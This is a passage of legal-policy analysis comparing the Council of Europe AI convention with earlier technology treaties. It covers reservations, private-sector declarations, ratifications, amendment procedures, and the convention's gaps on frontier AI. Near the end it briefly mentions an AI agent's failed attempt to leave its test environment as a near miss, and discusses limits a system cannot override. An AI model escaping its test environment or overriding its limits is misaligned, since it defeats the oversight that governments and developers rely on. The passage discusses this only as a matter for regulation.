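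Article 36 suits an established medical practice better than a new technology. In 1997 no country had a law explicitly allowing heritable gene editing, so no state had such a law to protect with a reservation to Article 13. A party that passed one today could not make a reservation. However, a state that has not yet ratified can legislate first. France signed in 1997 and ratified in December 2011, citing an act its parliament had passed that July. Britain could in principle join now and use a reservation to protect its 2015 rules on mitochondrial donation.

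### The Cybercrime Convention: a closed list

Article 42 of the Cybercrime Convention lists nine provisions that allow reservations and rules out all others. The Council of Europe explains that the drafters wanted the "largest possible number of States" to join while keeping some of their own legal concepts, but limited the reservations so that the treaty would apply as uniformly as possible.

The United States made six reservations. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005) explains that four fit the treaty's offences to existing American law. The fifth covers crimes on American ships and aircraft abroad, over which American courts do not always have jurisdiction. The sixth concerns the federal system, because Congress can normally punish computer crime only if it affects interstate or foreign commerce or another federal interest. An attack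 on a single computer with no network connection may therefore be a matter for state law. With these reservations and five declarations, the United States needed no new legislation to join.

Some reservations have become more important as technology has changed. Andorra in 2016 and Argentina in 2018 opted out of the Council of Europe treaty's requirement to criminalise realistic child abuse images that involve no real child. AI can now generate such images in seconds, and the treaty does not oblige either country to punish people who make them, although their own laws may do so. States can withdraw reservations, and Argentina withdrew a different one, on possessing abuse images, after five weeks.

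States also set different thresholds for surveillance. Australia provides for collecting traffic data in real time only for crimes that carry at least three years in prison and other offences its law classes as serious. New Zealand, which joined in 2025, set its threshold at seven years, according to the Council of Europe treaty's record of changes. An Australian request for live traffic data about a crime with a five-year sentence might therefore fail in New Zealand.

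### The AI convention: one reservation only

Article 34 of the AI convention allows a single reservation, for countries whose constitutions divide power between a central government and states or provinces. Such a country may limit its duties under the treaty to what that division permits, but the treaty must still apply to the central government. On matters within the states' own powers, the central government must inform them of the treaty's provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage the states to act. If Canada used this reservation, its central government would have to assess the risks of its own AI systems, but Canada would not be in breach if a province ignored the treaty on matters the constitution leaves to the provinces. No signatory had used the reservation by 23 October 2026.

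The AI convention's rule on reservations looks much stricter than the Cybercrime Convention's, which allows nine. The difference is smaller in practice, because the AI convention's duties are so flexible that few governments would need a reservation. States can already leave out national security and choose their own measures "as appropriate". The largest choice they have, how to cover private companies, is written into Article 3.

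### How companies became a matter of choice

The AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. Whether it should also cover other companies was one of the most disputed questions in the negotiations. Hoxtell describes an opt-out model, in which the treaty would have covered these companies unless a state exempted itself, and a rival opt-in model, in which it would have covered them only if a state chose to include them.

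European officials wanted the opt-out model, which matched the EU's AI Act. They argued that excluding companies would undermine the treaty, and that it should at least establish that companies have responsibilities. The Americans insisted on the opt-in model, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. The Biden administration's order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators could not promise to regulate companies.

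Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model prevailed, though each state must openly declare its choice as a concession to the European Commission. The final text is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles, remedies and risk duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". A state that chose the second option and then did nothing would be in breach.

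The treaty does not define "appropriate", and a state that chooses other measures need not impose any of the specific duties in those chapters on companies. Civil-society groups objected that most of the danger to human rights comes from AI that private companies design and use. The wording allowed the United States to sign without openly exempting its companies from a human-rights treaty.

### Norway, Ukraine and the EU

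States may make the declaration when they sign or when they ratify. By 23 October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had made one, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Norway declared on the day the treaty opened for signature that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without exceptions. A Norwegian bank that scores loan applicants with AI would have to meet rules based on the same principles as those for a public agency, though Norway could choose the form of those rules.

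Ukraine chose the "other appropriate measures" option when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no measure, so a Ukrainian bank could not use it to tell what to expect. This is probably all the article requires at this stage, since a state only has to indicate which option it is taking. If Ukraine becomes a party, it will have two years to report to the other parties on what it has done.

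The EU declared on ratifying that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act, and added that other EU law might contribute. This resembles Norway's choice but gives companies more certainty, because the Act already contains detailed rules. It may also cover less, because the declaration refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, whereas the treaty covers the whole life of a system, including its design and development. The declaration does not add duties that the AI Act lacks, which also affects how far the treaty reaches frontier models.

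Parties may amend their declarations at any time. A government that began with other measures can move to full application once its parliament has passed an AI law, and Norway could move from full application to other measures. The only condition is that the new measures must still fit the treaty's object and purpose.

### Signatures and parties

Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the AI convention on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). This was the second ratification and the first by a Council of Europe member state. The November list contained no further ratification when it was last updated. Three more are needed for the treaty to enter into force, at least two of them from member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force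 on 1 April 2027.

Some websites wrongly report that the Council of Europe's AI treaty has already entered into force. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) includes an August 2025 update announcing that the treaty would enter into force that November after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova. The United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova had only signed it, and France has not signed it individually because the EU signed for all its members.

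The table shows how the four treaties stood in late 2026, except that the figures for Convention 108 date from 2025.

| Treaty | Opened | In force | Parties | Parties outside the Council of Europe | Signed, not ratified | Ratifications after 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | January 1981 | October 1985 | 55 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Biomedicine convention | April 1997 | December 1999 | 31 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
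| Cybercrime Convention | November 2001 | July 2004 | 82 | 37 | 2 | 4 |
| AI convention | September 2024 | Not yet | 0 (2 ratifications) | None yet | 19 | 2 |

The Cybercrime Convention will have 84 parties by February 2027, once Seychelles and Kazakhstan have joined. Convention 108+ was four ratifications short of its threshold of 38 in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

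### Whether flexibility brings states in

The AI convention's negotiators accepted loose duties because they expected these to attract more states. The compromise over companies has so far produced signatures but no ratifications from the four governments that pressed for it: the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Until they ratify, they have not accepted the treaty's duties towards their own populations.

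It is too early to call this a failure. Convention 108 also had two ratifications after 26 months. States outside the Council of Europe can be slow to ratify even a treaty they want. The United States, Japan, Canada and South Africa all helped negotiate the Cybercrime Convention and signed it on the first day, but the United States took almost five years to ratify, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen. South Africa still has not ratified after 25 years.

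The total of 21 signatories also understates the AI convention's reach. The EU's signature covers 27 countries, so the signatories represent 47 states. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. But EU countries are joining through the EU, which leaves far fewer states to supply the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe members. Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as India and Brazil, cannot join until the treaty is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite them.

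The older treaties provide little evidence that allowing reservations attracts states. Convention 108 forbids reservations and has 55 parties, although it let states exempt certain categories of files, which made joining easier. Convention 108+ removed those exemptions and still has 34 ratifications. The biomedicine convention allows a reservation for any conflicting law and has 31 parties, all of them European. Britain could have used a reservation to keep its embryo-research rules, which were already in force in 1997, but it did not join. A reservation would not have satisfied the German critics, who wanted a stricter treaty. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, from a German bioethics centre, reports that most ethicists and lawyers now consider the more sweeping criticism mistaken, yet Germany has not joined.

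The Cybercrime Convention is the best evidence that allowing reservations brings in more parties, since American ratification depended on them. But the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations also expected the convention to help American prosecutors obtain electronic evidence from abroad, even in cases such as money laundering or racketeering where the other country might not treat the conduct as a crime, so the reservations removed legal obstacles for a government that already wanted to join.

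The AI convention offers much less in return. A party gets a seat at meetings, some exchange of information and perhaps a better reputation, but no evidence for its prosecutors and no guaranteed access to a market. Governments can get most of the reputational benefit by signing without ratifying. If the United States and its allies never ratify, the negotiators will have weakened the rules on companies without gaining the members they hoped to attract. This would matter little in Norway and the EU, which have chosen to apply the treaty's duties to companies anyway. People in states that choose "other appropriate measures" and have no AI law of their own would be left with less protection.

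## How the treaties are updated after adoption

The Council of Europe's technology treaties provide for several kinds of update, which differ in how long they take and how many states they reach. For example, a government that joined the AI convention on loose terms could accept stricter ones later if enough other governments wanted them.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who must agree | Whom it binds |
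|---|---|---|---|
| Additional protocol | The Committee of Ministers, usually after a proposal from experts or the Parliamentary Assembly | The Committee of Ministers, then each state for itself | States that ratify it |
| Amendment to the AI convention (Article 28) | A party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | Every party |
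| Amendment to the biomedicine convention (Article 32) | A party, the bioethics committee or the Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds of the votes in the bioethics committee, the Committee of Ministers, then five parties | Parties that accept it |
| Amending protocol to Convention 108 | The Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, then all parties or at least 38 | States that ratify it |
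| Re-examination of the biomedicine convention | The bioethics committee | The bioethics committee | Nobody, unless an amendment or protocol follows |
| Guidance from a treaty committee | The committee | The committee | Nobody directly |
| Recommendation under the AI convention (Article 23) | The conference of the parties | The conference, under voting rules it has yet to write | Nobody directly |

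### Additional protocols

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe a framework convention and its protocols as a two-step method. A government can join the convention without committing itself to a protocol, so one reluctant state cannot block the others. For example, the United States, whose constitution protects most hate speech, joined the Cybercrime Convention but not its protocol on racist material.

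A state can usually join a treaty without joining its protocols, but most protocols are open only to parties to the main treaty. A state cannot ratify a protocol to the biomedicine convention, for example, unless it also ratifies the convention. Britain bans the cloning of babies in its own law, but it could not join the cloning protocol without also joining the convention, which it has stayed out of because of the rule on embryo research.

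States may also never take the second step. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights* (2005), experts starting work on a protocol about medical research decided in March 1992 to leave laboratory research on embryos to a separate protocol on the embryo and foetus, but that protocol does not exist. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which Villalobos and Maas cite, set detailed rules on shipping waste and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted the liability protocol in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to enter into force.

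The AI convention has no article on protocols. Its preamble allows for further instruments, and Article 23 lists "possible supplementation" among the subjects for the conference of the parties. The Committee of Ministers would have to commission and adopt a protocol as it does any other Council of Europe treaty.

### Amendments that need everyone

Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the conference of the parties gives its opinion on a proposed amendment, and the Committee of Ministers may then approve it. The amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after every party has accepted it.

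Only Council of Europe governments sit on the Committee of Ministers. Türkiye could therefore vote on an amendment even though it has not signed the convention, while Japan could not, even as a party. Japan could still block the amendment for everyone by refusing to accept it.

The convention will become harder to amend as more states join, because a single slow parliament is enough to hold up an amendment. Suppose each party independently has a 95% chance of accepting an uncontroversial amendment within five years. The chance that all of them accept in time is about 77% with five parties (0.95⁵) and about 6% with 55 parties (0.95⁵⁵), as many as Convention 108 has. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence one another.

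Convention 108 also requires all parties to accept an amendment before it takes effect. In 1999 the Committee of Ministers approved an amendment that would let the European Communities, now part of the EU, join the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Treaties* page still lists it as awaiting acceptance by all parties.

Convention 108+ has a simpler procedure for some amendments. The Committee of Ministers may decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years unless a party objects. The Council of Europe explains that this procedure is for "minor and technical amendments" and preserves the principle that all parties must consent. Article 28 of the AI convention has no equivalent procedure.

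The biomedicine convention has a much lower threshold. Under Article 32, an amendment takes effect once five parties have accepted it, at least four of them Council of Europe members, and it binds only the parties that accept it. A change to Article 13 would therefore not have needed every party's consent. The committee that re-examined the article decided against an amendment for other reasons.

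Unanimity has the advantage that all parties follow the same text and no majority can impose a duty on a state that never accepted it. But Villalobos and Maas suggest that the AI convention may be "less adaptive over time", and Article 28 gives good grounds for that worry.

### Reviews and recommendations

Article 32 of the biomedicine convention also requires the bioethics committee to examine the treaty to monitor scientific developments. The first examination was due within five years of the treaty's entry into force, by December 2004, and the committee chooses the intervals after that.

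The duty is only to examine the text, and governments may leave it unchanged. The committee began re-examining Article 13 only in November 2020, two years after the birth of the gene-edited twins. Setting a review date can make officials consider a question, but it doesn't ensure that they do so at the right time.

The AI convention does not set a date for its first review. The parties must "consult periodically", and the Secretary General must convene them if a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The conference of the parties can meet only once the convention is in force, and it then has twelve months to agree on its rules of procedure by consensus. That could be difficult, since the UN cybercrime negotiators failed to agree on theirs in January 2026.

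Once the AI convention's conference of the parties exists, it may make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the treaty. A recommendation is not binding by itself, but it can carry legal weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take into account a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning. If every party to the AI convention supported a recommendation that a model used inside a company counts as "available for use", a government would later find it hard to argue otherwise.

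A recommendation carries much less weight in interpreting a treaty when some parties oppose it. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission about killing whales for research. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan on other grounds, but held that many of these resolutions could not count as an agreement on the treaty's meaning because they had passed without the support of all parties, including Japan.

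Guidance from the committees of the older treaties has similar limits. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026) reported that the Council's conventions already criminalise creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Governments did not have to ratify anything for this reading to apply, but it does not override the reservations that Andorra and Argentina made to the Cybercrime Convention.

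### How long new rules take

The table below shows how long five protocols took to get from the event that started work on them to the Committee of Ministers' adoption of the text, and from adoption to entry into force. Choosing the starting event involves some judgement. The second cybercrime protocol, for instance, would have a longer time to adoption if counted from the studies before its negotiating mandate.

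| Protocol | Starting point | Years to adopted text | Years from text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Announcement of Dolly the sheep, February 1997 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Biomedical research | Committee of Ministers' instruction, September 1991 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| First cybercrime protocol (racist material) | Parliamentary Assembly's recommendation, April 2001 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Second cybercrime protocol (electronic evidence) | Negotiating mandate, June 2017 | 4.4 | Not in force after 5.0 |
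| Amending protocol to Convention 108 | Justice ministers' resolution, November 2010 | 7.5 | Not in force after 8.5 |

Drafting times for protocols vary widely. The cloning protocol took about eight months because governments already agreed on what they wanted to ban and needed only a short text. The research protocol took almost thirteen years, partly because the same committee was writing the main convention. The research protocol's working party suspended its work from September 1992 to April 1997.

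Ratification times were much more uniform. The three protocols in force each needed only five ratifications, but each took more than three years to get them and complete the short waiting period that followed. Even if drafters could write a new rule in months, this record suggests it would take at least three more years to bind anyone.

The second cybercrime protocol also needs five ratifications to enter into force. It opened for signature in May 2022, and by December 2025 it had 52 signatures and two ratifications, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Hungary ratified it in February 2026, the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) reports, and Costa Rica became the fourth that spring. The delay probably has more to do with legal reform than with lack of interest, because a state has to bring its laws into line with a protocol's precise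 duties before it can ratify. This protocol lets police ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details, and CADE reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with it.

### Waiting for Convention 108+

The 2018 amending protocol to Convention 108 has to meet a much higher threshold. It was to enter into force when all parties to Convention 108 had ratified it or, from 11 October 2023, when at least 38 of them had. An amending protocol rewrites a shared text, so a low threshold would leave a few states with the new version and the rest with the old one. On adopting the protocol, the Committee of Ministers said it wanted an "all-encompassing legal regime" and urged states to bring the protocol into force within three years of its opening for signature (Council of Europe, 2018). That target date passed in October 2021.

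On 15 May 2026, Moldova became the 34th state to ratify the protocol. The Council of Europe's lists of treaty changes for October and early November 2026 include no further ratifications, so the protocol is still four short of the number it needs.

The dates in the Dutch government's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* indicate how much of the delay comes from the ratification threshold. Poland became the fifth state to ratify in June 2020. Under the usual requirement of five ratifications and a three-month wait, the modernised treaty would have entered into force in October 2020, less than two and a half years after its adoption and faster than any of the three protocols that did enter into force.

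The same record shows that ratifications have slowed. Eleven states ratified in 2023, none in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026. If the average since 2024 of one a year continued, the protocol would reach 38 ratifications around 2030, twenty years after the ministers asked for a revision.

Twelve signatories have yet to ratify the protocol. One is Russia, whose signature has been suspended since March 2022, and seven are EU countries, including Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. Any four of those seven could bring the protocol into force, but their governments have little domestic reason to hurry because their residents already have similar rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The European Commission proposed that regulation in January 2012, more than a year after the ministers' resolution on Convention 108. EU regulations need no ratification, so it has applied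 across the EU since 25 May 2018, a week after the Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol.

Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will provisionally apply the protocol amending Convention 108 before it enters into force. Norway has applied it this way since February 2019 without ratifying it. If the protocol reaches 38 ratifications, it will bind only the states that have ratified it, and about 17 parties to Convention 108 will remain under the 1981 text.

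### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Governments have designed much faster procedures for other treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists through an "adjustment". They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN notifies them, including any that voted against it. A government that cannot accept the adjustment has to leave the treaty.

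The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990, the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they brought the date forward to 1996.

At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties tightened the limits on the listed chemicals by adjustment and added new chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, by amendment, which needed ratification. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, after about eight months, and the amendment in August 1992, after about 25 months.

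### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a different solution after ordinary ratification failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments agreed on six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on the safety of life at sea, but none entered into force because too few states formally accepted them.

Under the replacement convention, SOLAS 1974, a state's silence counts as acceptance of an amendment instead of refusal. A two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting can adopt amendments to most of the technical annex. An amendment is deemed accepted on a set date, normally one to two years later, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months after that date. An individual state can still opt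 out by objecting.

Governments used this procedure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to impose security duties on ships and ports, such as appointing security officers and writing security plans. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules became binding worldwide in July 2004, less than three years after the attacks. The cloning protocol, the fastest in the table above, took four years to bind its first five states.

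### Why states accepted speed there

The Montreal Protocol sets measurable limits. Each party reports how many tonnes of each chemical it produces, imports and exports, and these amounts are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. When the parties lower a limit from 50% to zero, the new duty is clear. Parties to a treaty that requires "appropriate measures" could not tighten that duty in the same way, because it sets no measurable limit.

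The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had trusted scientific advice. British researchers had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and Article 6 of the protocol requires expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments could therefore defend an adjustment at home with evidence checked by panels independent of any single government.

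Few companies made the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Regulators knew whom to supervise, and a faster phase-out could even benefit the large producers once they had substitutes to sell. China and India joined the treaty after the richer parties agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals.

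Shipping fits this explanation less well, since there are thousands of shipowners. But relatively few countries register most of the world's tonnage, inspectors can check a ship's equipment in port, and IMO committees do the technical work. Shipowners also have a strong interest in uniform rules, because a ship that meets one country's standard but fails another's cannot trade freely.

Fast procedures have still drawn objections because they let officials at a conference change a country's obligations without a vote in its parliament. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American environmental group argued that the US government had to follow later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. A federal appeals court, concerned about letting an international body make US law, held that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The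 decisions were weaker than adjustments, but the objection would be stronger for a human-rights treaty, whose rules affect courts, police and intelligence services.

Both fast procedures also apply only to kinds of duties that states have already accepted. The Montreal parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by adjustment, but they need ratifications to add a new one. At the IMO, tacit acceptance covers the technical annex, while the main articles of SOLAS still need express acceptance. The Council of Europe's committees are reasonably quick when they work within an existing rule. The clarifications of Article 13 took about 19 months and applied to all the biomedicine convention's parties at once, though they added no duty. New duties have taken at least four years from start to finish, and only 24 of the convention's 31 parties have accepted even the cloning ban.

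The AI convention requires every party to accept an amendment, however small, before it takes effect. The drafters could have borrowed the biomedicine convention's rule that five acceptances are enough, or the three-year procedure for minor changes in Convention 108+. They could not simply have copied the Montreal procedure, because their treaty has no annex, list or number to adjust, and in 2024 governments had not agreed on any unit for measuring the danger of an AI system.

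## What the AI convention already requires for frontier models

Every party would have to accept an amendment to the AI convention, so governments will probably have to work with the present wording for years. That wording does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. Some governments have written rules specifically for the most capable models, and comparing the convention with those rules is a fair way to see how much the convention already requires.

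### A checklist from current laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Broadly, it counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must publish their capability thresholds for such risks, meaning the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Every three months, developers must also send the state's emergency office their assessments of the danger from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in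 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the model's developer to run adversarial tests on it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how to comply and lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, whereas California relies on civil penalties.

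Many people want outsiders to test a model before its release, but neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires it. A national law cannot make one government prove its compliance to another, so the Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026.

The resulting checklist has six items: capability thresholds, outside testing before release, incident reporting, a power to halt a model, coverage of models used only internally, and verification between states.

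### Whether mass deaths fall under Article 16

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI from places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain and Japan. To qualify, a document had to define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to risks specific to it. Provisions on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction qualified automatically.

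The AI convention did not qualify. Its definition and Article 16 both cover AI systems in general, and it mentions neither of those dangers. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

Article 16 of the AI convention requires states to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. This duty could cover frontier models even though it isn't aimed at them, if the harm people fear from them counts as an impact on human rights. Similarly, a law that requires employers to keep workplaces safe covers a robot invented after the law was passed.

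There is a good argument that the article covers risks such as an engineered epidemic. It refers to "actual and potential impacts", and Article 4 ties the convention to states' existing human-rights obligations. The treaties that the Council of Europe lists as relevant include the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both protect the right to life. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would have an impact on that right in the ordinary sense of the word. The commentary also accepts that some adverse impacts could lead to human-rights violations "throughout the whole society".

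The convention's drafters took into account the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and drew on the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A government could argue that the drafters had seen the word "catastrophic" and left it out of the convention.

The same government could also cite the preamble, which describes the convention as intended to address "specific challenges" and to encourage states to consider "wider risks". Its first example of a wider risk is human health, so on this reading states are encouraged to consider an epidemic but have no duty to address it. But the other examples include employment and the environment, and an AI system that discriminates against job applicants plainly falls under the convention, so a wider risk can still affect a protected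 right. The preamble's open-ended list slightly supports a broad reading, but a state cannot breach a passage that only encourages consideration.

A stronger objection comes from the commentary on Article 9, on accountability, where the drafters explain that "adverse impacts" on human rights refer principally to states' existing obligations. If a terrorist used a chatbot to start an epidemic, the state would have violated the right to life only if it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and the case law leaves unclear how far that duty covers dangers nobody has seen. But the drafters used "violations" in Article 14, on remedies, and chose the broader "impacts" for Article 16. Article 16 is a duty to look ahead, so it would make little sense to read it as covering only harm for which a court would already hold the state responsible.

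Article 16 covers risks from uses that a developer did not intend, such as a chatbot helping with a virus. It requires states to consider a system's "intended use", but also its context, and the article's first paragraph applies to any risk that a system poses.

The reading is convincing for mass deaths. It is less secure for a lasting loss of human control, which might not kill anyone at first. Article 5 protects democratic institutions, and the Council of Europe mentions the separation of powers and effective oversight of the executive. A group of officials who used AI agents to seize power would clearly fall under it. But Article 5(1) obliges states to seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine" these institutions, which suggests a human user. An AI system that disabled a government's computers on its own would fit better under Article 5(2), which protects democratic processes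 during all activities in a system's life. That paragraph's examples are public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely, so a lawyer would have to interpret it more broadly than they suggest.

Even if Article 16 is read broadly enough to cover the danger, the duty it imposes lets each state decide how much to do. The checklist is useful for testing what that duty requires in practice.

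### Duties that concern the developer

The convention has no capability threshold and does not require anyone to set one. Besides Article 16, the nearest provision is Article 12, under which states take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems, which "could include" requirements on quality and security. The commentary goes further and calls for systems that are safe by design and for assurance schemes to help assess "more open-ended risks", a reasonable description of what frontier developers need.

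Reliability and safety are different properties. A model that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas whenever asked is reliable, and greater accuracy makes it more dangerous. A state could conscientiously carry out Article 12 by reducing chatbots' factual errors without ever considering weapons.

Article 8 is more promising, although it gets less attention. Each state must ensure that AI systems face "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" tailored to their particular uses and risks. The article does not include the words "as appropriate", and requirements tailored to risk ought to be stricter for a model that might help to kill thousands of people. The Council of Europe suggests audits, continuous monitoring of developing capabilities, and in some cases protection for whistleblowers. A state with a frontier developer but no oversight requirements for it would have trouble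 defending itself. But under the commentary, ethical guidelines and codes of practice also count as oversight, so a government could probably comply without passing a law.

States must require testing "where appropriate", but the developer may do this testing itself. Neither Article 8 nor Article 16 requires outsiders to test a model before its release. Self-assessment is also the usual arrangement elsewhere. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party; some do both. Only six of the 136 are binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

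The commentary on Article 15, which guarantees procedural safeguards for people whom AI significantly affects, comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI. It recommends that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. The drafters were thinking of systems that make or inform decisions about people. An agent that manages a company's servers would need the same limits, but the passage does not clearly cover it. National rules also rarely include tests of whether a person can stop a system. Schwab and colleagues found four provisions on such tests, three in New South Wales and one in India.

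The disputed research exemption determines whether the convention covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Even if the convention does cover such a model, no article requires anything like the assessments that California requires every three months.

### Duties that concern governments

No article obliges a company to tell its own government about a dangerous ability it finds in an unreleased model. If the government learns of it, for instance from its own testing, its duty to share information under Article 25(2) applies despite the research exemption. The article also encourages the parties to involve states that have not joined, so a European government could use the same channel to warn China.

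None of the national laws on the checklist provides for the kind of exchange in Article 25(2). Companies in California report to a state office, and CalMatters notes that the legislation exempts these reports from public-records requests. Article 25(2) is still limited, because governments can pass on only what they know. They can also withhold a warning that would reveal an intelligence service's work, because the convention lets them leave out activities that protect national security.

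Near misses, such as an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, harm nobody but could provide evidence that makes a speculative risk measurable. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no duty to report near misses in either SB 53 or the AI Act. Article 25(2) of the convention is broader in this respect because it covers "risks" as well as effects.

The convention obliges states to consider banning certain uses of AI, but it does not require them to have the power to halt a model. Article 26 is firmer, requiring every party to have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources".

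This requirement could be hard to meet for frontier models. If the United Kingdom joined and designated its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, the institute would have the expertise but not the powers. Schwab and colleagues report that it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. The British data protection regulator has legal powers but was not set up to judge whether a model could help to make a weapon. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

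However, a state's oversight body monitors compliance with the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", and the commentary accepts voluntary measures for private companies. If a state relied on voluntary commitments, the body would have no law to enforce against a developer and would arguably need no power to stop one.

The convention relies on reports for oversight between states. Each party must describe its measures to the conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029. The convention has no inspectors to check the reports. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they agree on.

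| Item | Closest articles | Strength of the duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 12, 16(2) | States must weigh severity and probability; measures on reliability only "as appropriate" | No threshold, and no duty to set one |
| Outside testing before release | 8, 16(2) | States must ensure "adequate" oversight; testing only "where appropriate" | The developer may do all the testing |
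| Incident reporting | 16(3), 25(2) | States must share information "as appropriate" | No duty on companies to report, and no deadline |
| Power to halt a model | 16(4), 26 | States must consider bans on uses they judge incompatible, and must have an oversight body | No duty to have a power to stop a model |
| Models used only internally | 3(3), 16 | Disputed | No regular assessment of internal use |
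| Verification between states | 24, 29 | States must report on their own measures | No inspection or independent check |

### What the EU's declaration adds

EU governments approved the convention on 21 April 2026. Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. (The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from EU countries and is separate from the Council of Europe.) The EU's declaration on private companies also relies on the AI Act.

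Article 55 of the Act is therefore how the EU complies with the convention for frontier models. If another party asks how the EU assesses the risk that a chatbot could help someone make a virus, the EU can point to binding duties and an office that enforces them. It could fill in much of the table above from its own law, but it would have to leave verification between states blank, and the Act does not fully settle how to treat models that developers never release.

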